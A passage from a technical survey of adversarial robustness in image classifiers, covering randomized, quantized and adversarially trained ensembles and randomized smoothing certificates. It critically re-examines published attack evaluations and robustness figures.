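Most of the apparent gain comes from wrong guesses, and an attacker who targets all five precisions at once doesn't have to guess. If the true robust accuracy at each precision is 40%, robust accuracy under the best joint attack is between 40% and 56%. It is 40% if, for each image, one perturbation works at every precision that has an adversarial example. Where it falls in that range can't be inferred from the 56% figure.

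Fu and colleagues relied on a similar average. They noted that the mean accuracy across precisions was higher than the full-precision network's 51.2%, and took this as a sign that choosing the precision at random could be an effective defence.

Choosing the precision at random also gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. A perturbation that fools only one of the five precisions works 20% of the time, but if the attacker can submit it ten times, it has an 89% chance of working at least once. Robust accuracy measures a single attempt, so it overstates the protection of a system that allows repeated attempts.

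### Averaging over the random choices

The standard way to attack a random defence is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker averages the gradient over T random draws and uses the result in PGD:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(f(x,z),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L\big(f(x,z_t),y\big).$$

Here z stands for everything the defence chooses at random, and z₁ to z_T are the attacker's own draws of z. The attacker only needs to know how the defence draws z, not the value it drew.

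The number of draws matters because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the random choices make a pixel's gradient normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times its mean. One draw then gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 16 draws gives it 66% of the time, 100 draws 84% and 400 draws 98%. An evaluator should therefore keep adding draws until the defence's accuracy stops falling.

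Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed how much the averaging can change a result. They tested parametric noise injection, a defence by Rakin and colleagues that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. The defence showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking, an absence that many designers of random defences had treated as proof that their results were genuine.

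Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. At ε = 4/255, ten steps of PGD left 50.9% accuracy without noise and 60.6% with one form of weight noise. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with it fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. The usual checks had not revealed this. They recommend adding an EOT attack to those checks, but warn that it may still miss some cases of masking.

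With random precision, an attacker can compute the average output exactly by running every precision once per step. Fu and colleagues ran such an attack, E-PGD, on the average output of all candidate precisions. Accuracy was 60.14% after 20 steps and 60.08% after 100, so more steps would probably not have helped. They concluded that the defence was effective even against an attacker who knew all the candidate precisions.

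But AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 54.56%, so E-PGD had overestimated it by at least 5.6 percentage points. The defence's advantage over the full-precision network shrank as the attacks improved, from 14.0 points under ordinary PGD to 9.0 under E-PGD and 7.4 under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy may be lower still, since AutoAttack's developers later added a check that warns evaluators when a model behaves randomly.

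Fu and colleagues wrote that they found none of the usual signs of masking, and cited the result for Bandits, an attack that uses no gradients. Their figures for two budgets suggest otherwise:

| Accuracy under Bandits | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 59.75% | 46.04% |
| Random Precision Switch | 71.75% | 70.52% |

Increasing the attack's budget by half lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by almost 14 points but Random Precision Switch's by only about one, and a larger budget that barely helps the attack is one of those signs. The Bandits attack estimates gradients by comparing the model's answers to successive queries, and if those queries run at different precisions, the comparison may be mostly noise.

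Without random precision, a network trained on fast gradient sign examples kept 41.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about ten points less than one trained on PGD examples. With random precision, the accuracies were 64.1% and 65.2%. A weaker training method should produce a weaker defence, so the small gap also suggests that the accuracies with random precision mostly reflect the mismatch in precision.

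### Why an averaged loss can miss the target

Averaging over every possible choice can still give a poor attack, even though it seems to remove the attacker's uncertainty. Dbouk and Shanbhag explained why in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which studied ensembles that pick one of several full-precision networks at random for each image.

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can still answer correctly when one member is fooled, if another is confident enough in the correct answer. If the ensemble instead picks a member at random, it answers wrongly whenever it picks the fooled one, however confident the others would have been. PGD on the averaged loss does not account for this difference.

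Suppose two members are equally likely to be chosen, their gradients are at right angles, and fooling either one takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.9ε. An attacker who follows one member's gradient fools that member, which cuts expected accuracy to 50%. The averaged gradient points halfway between the two, so under the linear calculation given earlier, a step of length ε along it moves only 0.71ε towards each member's boundary and fools neither. The averaged loss can still be higher after this step than after the single-member attack, because the step lowers the probability that both members assign to the correct class.

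Dbouk and Shanbhag used a more extreme case to prove that the attack can fail completely. Take two linear classifiers with scores

$$f_1(x) = w^{\top}x + b, \qquad f_2(x) = -w^{\top}x + b,$$

where b is positive and a positive score means the correct class. At x = 0, both are correct. Moving in the direction of w far enough fools the second, and moving the opposite way fools the first. But the two gradients cancel exactly at the starting point, so PGD never moves. A random start would usually break this tie, though it does not solve the problem in the previous example.

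Random restarts can even weaken the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag used PGD on the averaged loss to attack a randomized ensemble of two CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy under attack was 61.10% without a random start, but rose to 62.95% when the attack used ten random restarts and kept the perturbation with the highest averaged loss. The restarts increased the loss but caused fewer mistakes, so maximizing the averaged loss was inconsistent with the attacker's goal.

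### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is called ARC, for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". It starts with the member that the ensemble picks most often, then works through the others. For each member it does the following:

1. It approximates the member as linear near the current image, then finds the nearest decision boundary and the direction g that leads to it.
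2. It adds a multiple β of that direction to the current perturbation δ and rescales the sum to the allowed step length η:

$$\hat\delta = \eta\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}.$$

3. It calculates the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image and keeps the change only if that accuracy has not risen.

ARC chooses β so that the new perturbation crosses the member's boundary, if the boundary is within reach and the linear approximation holds. After the last member, ARC starts again from the new image.

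The third step measures the probability that the ensemble answers correctly, which the attacker wants to lower. It rejects a change that fools one member but lets another that is more likely to be chosen answer correctly again. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that when the members are binary linear classifiers and all of them are correct, ARC finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. It isn't guaranteed to find the one that fools the most members.

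They tested ARC on boosted adversarial training, a defence by Pinot and colleagues. It trains one network adversarially and a second on the adversarial examples of the first, then picks between them at random. The table compares the first network alone with the random pair:

| Dataset and budget | First network, PGD | Random pair, averaged loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
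| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| House numbers, ε = 8/255 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the random pair was less robust than its first network alone, although it had seemed to add 11 to 15 points. The sampling probabilities account for most of this. The ensemble picked the first network about 90% of the time, so if the second network is always wrong under attack, the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be about 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%. That is very close to the accuracy measured under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probabilities and found that always using the first network was best.

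They then built a random ensemble from three DVERGE networks, which learn from one another's adversarial examples. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for the other two but failed completely on those made for itself. An attack on any one network would therefore leave the ensemble with about 58% accuracy, two-thirds of 87%. At ε = 8/255, PGD on the averaged loss left 43.4%, and ARC left 14.9%. Perturbations that fooled several members were common, even though those made for one member rarely fooled the others.

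Fu and colleagues published a year before ARC appeared, so E-PGD was a reasonable choice. ARC would apply to their defence with little change. Each precision would count as an ensemble member, and the straight-through estimator would supply the gradients.

### How much randomization can gain

Randomization isn't useless in principle. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it helps an ensemble of two. They define a network's adversarial risk η as the share of images that it misclassifies under the best allowed perturbation, which is one minus its true robust accuracy. Let p be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either network but has no single perturbation that fools both. If the ensemble picks each network half the time, its risk is

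$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p).$$

On the images counted in p, the attacker has to choose which network to target and succeeds only half the time. The defence's random choice of network makes no difference if a single perturbation fools both.

The random ensemble is more robust than either network exactly when p is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Otherwise, the defender should always use the more robust network. Uneven odds, such as the 90% and 10% used in boosted adversarial training, can never be the single best choice.

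For example, if two networks each have 50% robust accuracy and p is 10%, choosing between them at random raises robust accuracy to 55%. If no image has a shared perturbation, p is 50% and robust accuracy reaches 75%, the highest possible for such a pair. But Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a large p is very hard to achieve in practice, because perturbations transfer between networks.

The rule also explains why boosted adversarial training fails. On CIFAR-10, PGD fools the first network on 54.3% of images, and the second network has a risk of 100%. Randomization would help only if p exceeded 45.7%. About 84% of the images on which the first network fails would have to have no perturbation that fools both networks, even though the second network fails on all of them.

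The possible gain grows with the number of members. A perturbation that fools only one of 13 equally likely precisions succeeds one time in 13. As with fixed ensembles, transfer tests cannot measure this gain. The precisions in Random Precision Switch all share the same underlying weights, which may make their weaknesses more alike than those of separately trained networks.

A random ensemble may also be less robust than its best member, because in the worst case its robust accuracy is the average of its members' robust accuracies. Fu and colleagues found that low precisions were easier to fool when the attack used the same precision, so including them could make the ensemble less robust than a single high-precision network. The ensemble's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 54.56%, is well above the full-precision network's 47.18%, but neither AutoAttack nor E-PGD searches for the perturbation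 that fools the most precisions. Part of the difference may be a real gain in robustness, and an attack like ARC would show how much.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theory to design a training method called BARRE, which adds networks to an ensemble one at a time. They report that the resulting random ensembles match the robustness of adversarial training and of ensembles that run every member, with a fraction of the computation. All the networks in these ensembles run at full precision.

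### Rounding at random

Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, kept the precision fixed and made the rounding itself random. Their stochastic quantizer turns a number v into one of a set of evenly spaced levels. In the simplest version, v lies between two levels, b₀ and b₁, and the quantizer picks b₁ with probability

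$$\frac{v - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}.$$

A value v that lies 40% of the way from the lower level to the upper level rounds up 40% of the time. A single result can be far from v, but the results average out to v over many draws.

Farkya and colleagues extended this to more distant levels. Their quantizer in effect picks a pair of levels on either side of v, then chooses between them by the same rule. The chance of picking levels i and j is proportional to

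$$\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_i}{\alpha}\Big)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_j}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where d is the distance from v, counted in levels. The setting α controls how far the rounding can go. With α = 2, a value 40% of the way between two levels goes to the lower one 47% of the time and the upper one 37% of the time. The other 16% of the time it goes one level further out in either direction.

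Their defence starts from an ordinary trained network and applies this rounding twice, first to the image and then to the features that the network passes to its final classifier. Both roundings use 16 levels, or 4 bits. Each pass through the network gives slightly different features, so Farkya and colleagues treat each pass as a member of an ensemble and combine the answers of 16 passes. The members share the same weights, so adding more takes no extra storage.

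The CIFAR-10 experiments use α = 16, which lets a value round to almost any level. If the levels run from 0 to 1, rounding shifts a mid-grey pixel by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.24, twelve times the perturbation budget of 0.02. Noise this large can drown out a small perturbation and provide some real robustness, but it also makes an attacker's gradients very noisy.

### The mutual-information term

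To make the members differ, Farkya and colleagues added two terms to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, I(\tilde X;\tilde T) + \mu\,(b_1^{T} - b_0^{T}).$$

X̃ is the randomly rounded image and T̃ is a randomly rounded feature. Their mutual information, I(X̃; T̃), measures how much the feature reveals about which rounded version of the image the network received. It can be written as a difference of two entropies:

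$$I(\tilde X;\tilde T) = H(\tilde T) - H(\tilde T \mid \tilde X).$$

H(T̃) measures how much the feature varies overall, and H(T̃ | X̃) measures how much it still varies for one fixed version of the image. The last term in the loss penalises widely spaced feature levels, because otherwise the network can amplify the rounding noise.

Lowering the mutual information doesn't necessarily raise H(T̃ | X̃), which Farkya and colleagues use as their measure of diversity, although they describe the two as equivalent. Suppose a feature has two levels. If every version of the image gives each level half the time, H(T̃) and H(T̃ | X̃) are both one bit. If every version always gives the same level, both are zero. The mutual information is zero in both cases, even though diversity is at its maximum in the first and absent in the second. The classification loss may favour one over the other, but the mutual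 information term alone doesn't require the members to differ.

In their experiments, diversity increased with α, and CIFAR-10 networks trained with larger β were more accurate under PGD. On MNIST, the best version in their main comparison had β = 0, so it did not use the mutual-information term.

### Did the attack converge?

Farkya and colleagues attacked the whole system with 10 to 40 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over several random draws. The last column gives the budget as their table lists it.

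| System | Attacker's draws per step | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 91.73% | 22.40% | 7.81% | 5.54% |
| Random rounding of the image only | 16 | 86.72% | 73.72% | 48.96% | 18.81% |
| Complete defence | 16 | 85.93% | 74.50% | 53.13% | 24.79% |
| Complete defence | 1 | 78.80% | 75.93% | 70.10% | 54.10% |

Most of the improvement comes from random rounding of the image. At ε = 0.02, the second quantizer and the extra training terms add only about four points.

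Accuracy under attack fell from 70% to 53% when the attacker used 16 draws. The two results are not directly comparable because accuracy without an attack also differed, at 79% and 86%, so the number of draws evidently affected the system's classifications as well as the attacker's gradients. Even so, the attack did far more damage with 16 draws, and Farkya and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they gave the attacker more. The 53% is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and more draws would probably lower it. They argue that the extra draws burden the attacker, but under the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, a slow attack counts as much as a fast one.

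Other results also suggest that the attack was weak. It left the ordinary network with 7.8% accuracy at ε = 0.02, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced an undefended member of EMPIR to almost zero at a somewhat larger budget. PGD is iterative, so it should do at least as well as the single-step fast gradient method, but at ε = 0.1 it left the complete defence with 24.8% accuracy, compared with 20.1% under the single-step method.

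That last comparison is uncertain because the paper gives two values for the larger PGD budget. The table lists ε = 0.1, but the text reports the same accuracies for ε = 10/255, or about 0.04. If the text is right, PGD should be compared with the single-step attack at 0.04, which left 33.0% accuracy, and PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. The text also calls the improvement at this budget six-fold, but 24.79% is only about 4.5 times 5.54%.

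The same warning sign appears in a separate comparison with EMPIR, where the table lists both attacks at 0.1. With 16 draws, the single-step attack left 15.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and PGD left 21.8%. On MNIST, PGD left 38.3% accuracy with 16 draws but only 27.9% with one, so adding draws seemed to make the attack weaker. Either result is a reason to look for a better attack before reporting a robust accuracy.

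Farkya and colleagues gave the attacker the same smooth approximation of the random rounding that they had used for training, with the same settings. Because the rounded value equals v on average, an attacker could instead use the straight-through estimator and average over hundreds of draws. Perturbations made on a copy of the network without random rounding are also worth trying, since a similar replacement gave the largest improvement against "ensemble everything everywhere" on CIFAR-10.

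The comparison with EMPIR contains a second error. Farkya and colleagues write that EMPIR kept 10.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.1, against 21.82% for the new defence. In Sen and colleagues' results, 10.69% is the undefended network's accuracy and EMPIR's is 13.55%, as it is in Farkya and colleagues' own table. The new defence's advantage is therefore 8.3 percentage points, not 11.1.

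Even the corrected figure compares the results of two weak attacks. By 2023, Tramèr and colleagues had reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of that budget. Farkya and colleagues also compared their defence with the 48.4% and 30.4% that Pang and colleagues originally reported for their ensemble, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the first figure to zero.

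## Ensembles whose members are adversarially trained or certified

The main version of EMPIR and the stochastic quantizer both start from networks without adversarial training, which are easy to fool. Combining models is more likely to add real robustness when the members are already hard to fool.

### Why robust members change the arithmetic

Under the linear calculation given earlier, if three members have gradients at right angles, an attacker needs a perturbation 1.41 times as long to change the majority vote as to fool one member. Whether this stops the attack depends on how much of the budget it takes to fool one member. If that takes 0.3ε, changing the vote takes 0.42ε, and the attack still succeeds easily. If adversarial training has raised the perturbation needed for one member to 0.8ε, changing the vote takes 1.13ε, which is over the budget.

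In this example, voting protects only the images for which fooling a single member requires a perturbation between 0.71ε and ε. An undefended network has few such images at the usual budget, but an adversarially trained one can have many. Under the Bandits attack, for example, Fu and colleagues' full-precision network kept 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 46% at 12/255. If fooling an ensemble of such networks required a perturbation 1.5 times as large for every image, accuracy at 12/255 would rise from 46% to 60%.

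That estimate is optimistic. The calculation applies to ℓ2 perturbations, and networks trained to resist the same attack may share more weaknesses than orthogonal gradients would imply.

### Training the ensemble as one model

In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) asked whether a defender should use extra computation for one larger network or for several smaller ones. Their ensembles averaged the probabilities of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. At each training step, they attacked the members jointly through the averaged output and trained all of them on the resulting images.

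The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 under a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its steps with the Adam optimizer:

| Model | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 9% | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 45% | 44% |
| One network with about twice the weights, adversarial training | 47% | 47% |
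| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | – | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% | 52% |

The ordinary pair looked fairly robust after 20 attack steps but lost almost all of that robustness after 500, while the adversarially trained models barely changed. Combining two separately trained networks added three percentage points to the accuracy of one, no more than doubling the size of a single network did. Training the pair together added another five points, most of the total gain.

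Grefenstette and colleagues tested a four-member ensemble more thoroughly. They attacked the margins between the members' logits to avoid gradients that vanish in the softmax, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. Averaging the four margin losses worked best. Capping each member's loss weakened the attack. This is expected when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, because making a fooled member more confident in its mistake can still help the attack.

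| Model | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

The members are poor classifiers on their own because the training required only their average to be right. The best member is therefore an odd baseline, though its 43.9% happens to be close to the 44% of the network trained alone. The last row shows accuracy with the softmax removed from each member, so that it cannot mask the gradient. Accuracy fell by only one point, which suggests that masking explains little of the ensemble's robustness.

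Grefenstette and colleagues said they could not completely rule out a stronger attack. The comparison at equal size used only the simpler attacks, so it also needs some caution. The four-member ensemble had 52% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 49.7% under the strongest attack. If the pair lost as much accuracy under the strongest attack and the larger single network lost none, the pair's five-point advantage would shrink to less than three.

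### A theory of why two networks make fewer errors

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tried to prove that an ensemble of adversarially trained networks beats a single one. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which makes it harder to separate similar images from different classes. Their theorem concerns these difficult cases, called ambiguous pairs. Two images from different classes form such a pair if

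$$\|x_i-x_j\|_2 \le \frac{1}{J B\sqrt{C(\tilde\lambda^2-\xi)}}.$$

C is the number of classes, λ̃ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, and B limits the size of a matrix built from the network's weights and activation slopes. J is an adjustable number greater than 2, and ξ is a constant no larger than λ̃².

The theorem compares a single network h with two networks, h⁰ and h¹, whose probabilities the ensemble averages:

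$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of } \tfrac12(h^0+h^1)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of } h\big].$$

Both sides are averages over ambiguous pairs and over the networks that meet the assumptions. The same result holds if the ensemble takes the higher of the two probabilities for each class.

The proof assumes that the networks are multilayer perceptrons, a simple design in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It also assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one image of the pair correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and gives the other image the same label with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. This must hold for either choice of the correctly classified image, so the network must get exactly one of the two right at least 85% of the time.

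An example with two classes and J = 4 shows why averaging helps. One network gives a cat picture 0.8 for "cat" and wrongly gives a similar dog picture 0.6 for "cat". The other gives the dog picture 0.8 for "dog" and wrongly gives the cat picture 0.6 for "dog". Each network gets one picture right, but their average gives the correct label 0.6 on both pictures, because each network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

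The theorem covers errors only on images already in the dataset, so it does not limit an attacker's search for a new image on which the average fails. Deng and Mu also acknowledge that it applies only to two networks. It is therefore a reason to expect fewer ordinary mistakes on difficult images, but it does not bound accuracy under a joint attack.

Deng and Mu used the theory to design a training method, iGAT, which makes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and usually assigns each one to the member that handles it best. They applied it to existing defences with eight small networks each and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose from 35.5% to 40.4% for the ensemble by Pang and colleagues, but only from 39.2% to 39.5% for DVERGE. Yu and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of earlier versions of both to below 3% at about the same ε. Deng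 and Mu's versions probably did better because their members were adversarially trained.

The combination rule still strongly affected accuracy. GAL, the ensemble with a penalty on similar gradients, kept 36.8% accuracy when it averaged its members' probabilities but only 9.3% when it used the highest probability any member gave each class. Under the second rule, one confidently wrong member can determine the prediction.

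### Several pruned versions of one network

*Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025) presents Efficient Ensemble Defense, the defence in this group most similar to a quantized ensemble. Its members are compressed copies of a single adversarially trained network. Pruning compresses each copy by setting its least important weights to zero. The copies can differ because different ways of scoring importance remove different weights.

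Jung and Song use four scoring methods and prune three copies with each, which gives 12 candidates. A quarter of the training data goes to every copy, and the three copies share out the rest. For a final ensemble with 80% of the weights removed, they prune each copy by 95%, so about four copies fit within the limit. They choose the members with a diversity score,

$$\mathrm{RD} = 1-\frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}},$$

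where p_one is the probability that an attack fools a randomly chosen member and p_two is the probability that it fools two. If each member fails half the time, independently, the score is 0.5. Jung and Song set the threshold at 0.7. As with transfer tests, a high score does not rule out perturbations that fool every member.

The selected members then train together. To classify an image, the system adds one member at a time to the average and stops early if the prediction looks settled and confident. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 network at ε = 8/255, with HARP, an earlier pruning method, for comparison:

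| Model | Weights | No attack | AutoAttack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 11.2 million | 87.1% | 48.0% | 1.00× |
| HARP, one pruned network | 2.2 million | 83.8% | 45.4% | 1.81× |
| Efficient Ensemble Defense | 5.6 million | 88.1% | 52.4% | 1.64× |
| Efficient Ensemble Defense | 2.2 million | 86.1% | 48.1% | 1.86× |
| Efficient Ensemble Defense | 0.6 million | 74.4% | 45.7% | 3.27× |

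With a fifth of the weights, the ensemble was as robust as the original network, and with half it was four points more robust. On larger datasets, with 90% of the weights removed from a ResNet-50, it was slightly less robust than the unpruned network, at 26.8% against 28.1% on CIFAR-100 and 26.9% against 28.8% on ImageNet. The ensemble mostly recovers robustness that pruning would otherwise lose.

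Jung and Song list the attacks and budgets in their experimental setup, but they don't say which output the attacks received or how the attacks handled the stopping rule, so it is unclear whether the attack was joint. The stopping rule also creates a weakness, because an attacker who makes the first few members confidently wrong may never have to fool the others. It also adds an abrupt decision that gradients do not capture.

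One of their comparisons suggests that this matters. In the half-size ensemble, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.4% with early stopping and 50.8% without it. Jung and Song think that extra members can conflict with one another, but a less effective attack would produce the same pattern. The 50.8% is easier to trust because an attacker can differentiate a plain average, and it is still 2.7 points higher than the unpruned network's accuracy. Some of that gain could come from longer training, since the base network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and the ensemble then had another 140 of pruning, fine-tuning and joint training.

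The half-size results are also inconsistent. Accuracy without an attack is 88.1% in one comparison and 86.2% in another. For photographs of house numbers, all five accuracies at 50% pruning are identical to those at 80%, which looks like a copying error.

A quantized ensemble could use the same method, with different bit-widths instead of different pruning scores. But a pruned network still has ordinary gradients, so standard attacks can reveal more about it than about a quantized one. Evaluating the quantized ensemble would also require good substitute gradients for the rounding.

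### What a certificate guarantees

Every accuracy so far in this section is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation up to a certain length, called the certified radius, changes the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within that radius, including joint attacks not yet invented.

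Randomized smoothing is the usual way to certify large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Moving the original image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the shares of the answers cannot change much. If the top class wins on at least a share p_A of the copies and every other class wins on at most p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

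$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.95 gives 0.41. The method estimates p_A conservatively from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the estimate is one half or less, the system abstains.

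The formula uses only the model's answers, so the model can be an entire ensemble. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) certified ensembles of five networks this way in *CEAR*. They trained the members on images with different amounts of noise and used softened labels from a teacher network. One version weights each member by its certified accuracy. Another combines the members' probabilities by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

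The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble.

| Model | r = 0, σ = 0.25 | r = 0.5, σ = 0.25 | r = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | r = 1, σ = 1 | r = 1.75, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 76% | 37% | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 30% | 16% | 6% |
| CEAR, weighted | 76% | 49% | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| CEAR, geometric median, same noise level for all members | 79% | 51% | 31% | 16% | 8% |

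Combining models clearly helps here, probably because averaging makes the answer steadier under noise, which raises p_A. The certified radii are still small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. At most 10% of images have a certificate that covers the whole budget (last column), and at this noise level the weighted ensemble classifies only 47% of images correctly even without an attack.

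The certificate applies to the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, so it does not cover a system that runs each member on just one noisy copy to save time.

Sadig and colleagues also attacked the ensembles with three of AutoAttack's methods. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time against the single network and 46.0% of the time against weighted CEAR. The comparison is unfair because they attacked the single network directly but tested the ensemble only with transfer attacks, each made against one member. An attack on all members at once could succeed far more often without contradicting the certificates.

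For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the single network took 33 seconds, weighted CEAR took 162 and the geometric median version took 171, about what one would expect from running five networks instead of one. These times probably exclude the sampling for certificates, since *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that certifying one network on only 500 images can take hours.

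### Certificates after quantization

A certificate for a full-precision model does not automatically cover a quantized copy, because the copy may answer differently on some of the noisy images. Ugare and colleagues worked out how much of the certificate survives. If the two models disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the quantized model has a certified radius of

$$R' = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\zeta),$$

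provided that p_A − ζ is above one half. For 8-bit networks, the average estimate of ζ was 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a ζ of 0.009 reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.62.

Very low precision could reduce the certified radius much more. If a 2-bit copy disagreed on 20% of the noisy images, the radius would fall to 0.26, and at 40% there would be no certificate. EMPIR's members would be poor candidates for this shortcut because they train separately, and the gap in their ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy means the full-precision member disagrees with each low-precision one on at least a tenth of the test images.

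A defender can avoid the problem by certifying the quantized ensemble directly. Randomized smoothing needs no gradients, so it works with rounded activations and majority votes. However, it requires many runs per image, and the added noise lowers accuracy. Low-precision members would reduce the compute needed for those runs on suitable hardware.

Other researchers have combined certification with quantization. *ARQ* (2024) presents a framework for mixed-precision networks that are meant to be accurate and certifiably robust. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version of smoothing that uses only integer arithmetic, achieves robustness similar to the floating-point method, and makes inference four to five times as efficient.

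But *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) disputes the proof behind the whole-number method. Whole-number noise takes only discrete values, so two different probabilities can lead to the same result in a step where the proof needs different results. If the proof is invalid, the method's radii would have no guarantee. Even if the method is correct, its radii come in fixed steps and can be smaller than the true ones, though a radius that is too small is still safe.

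The tests of EMPIR, the agreement filter by Bernhard and colleagues, Random Precision Switch, stochastic quantization, CEAR and Efficient Ensemble Defense all used image classifiers. Their results do not show how a quantized ensemble would perform on speech, text or other data.
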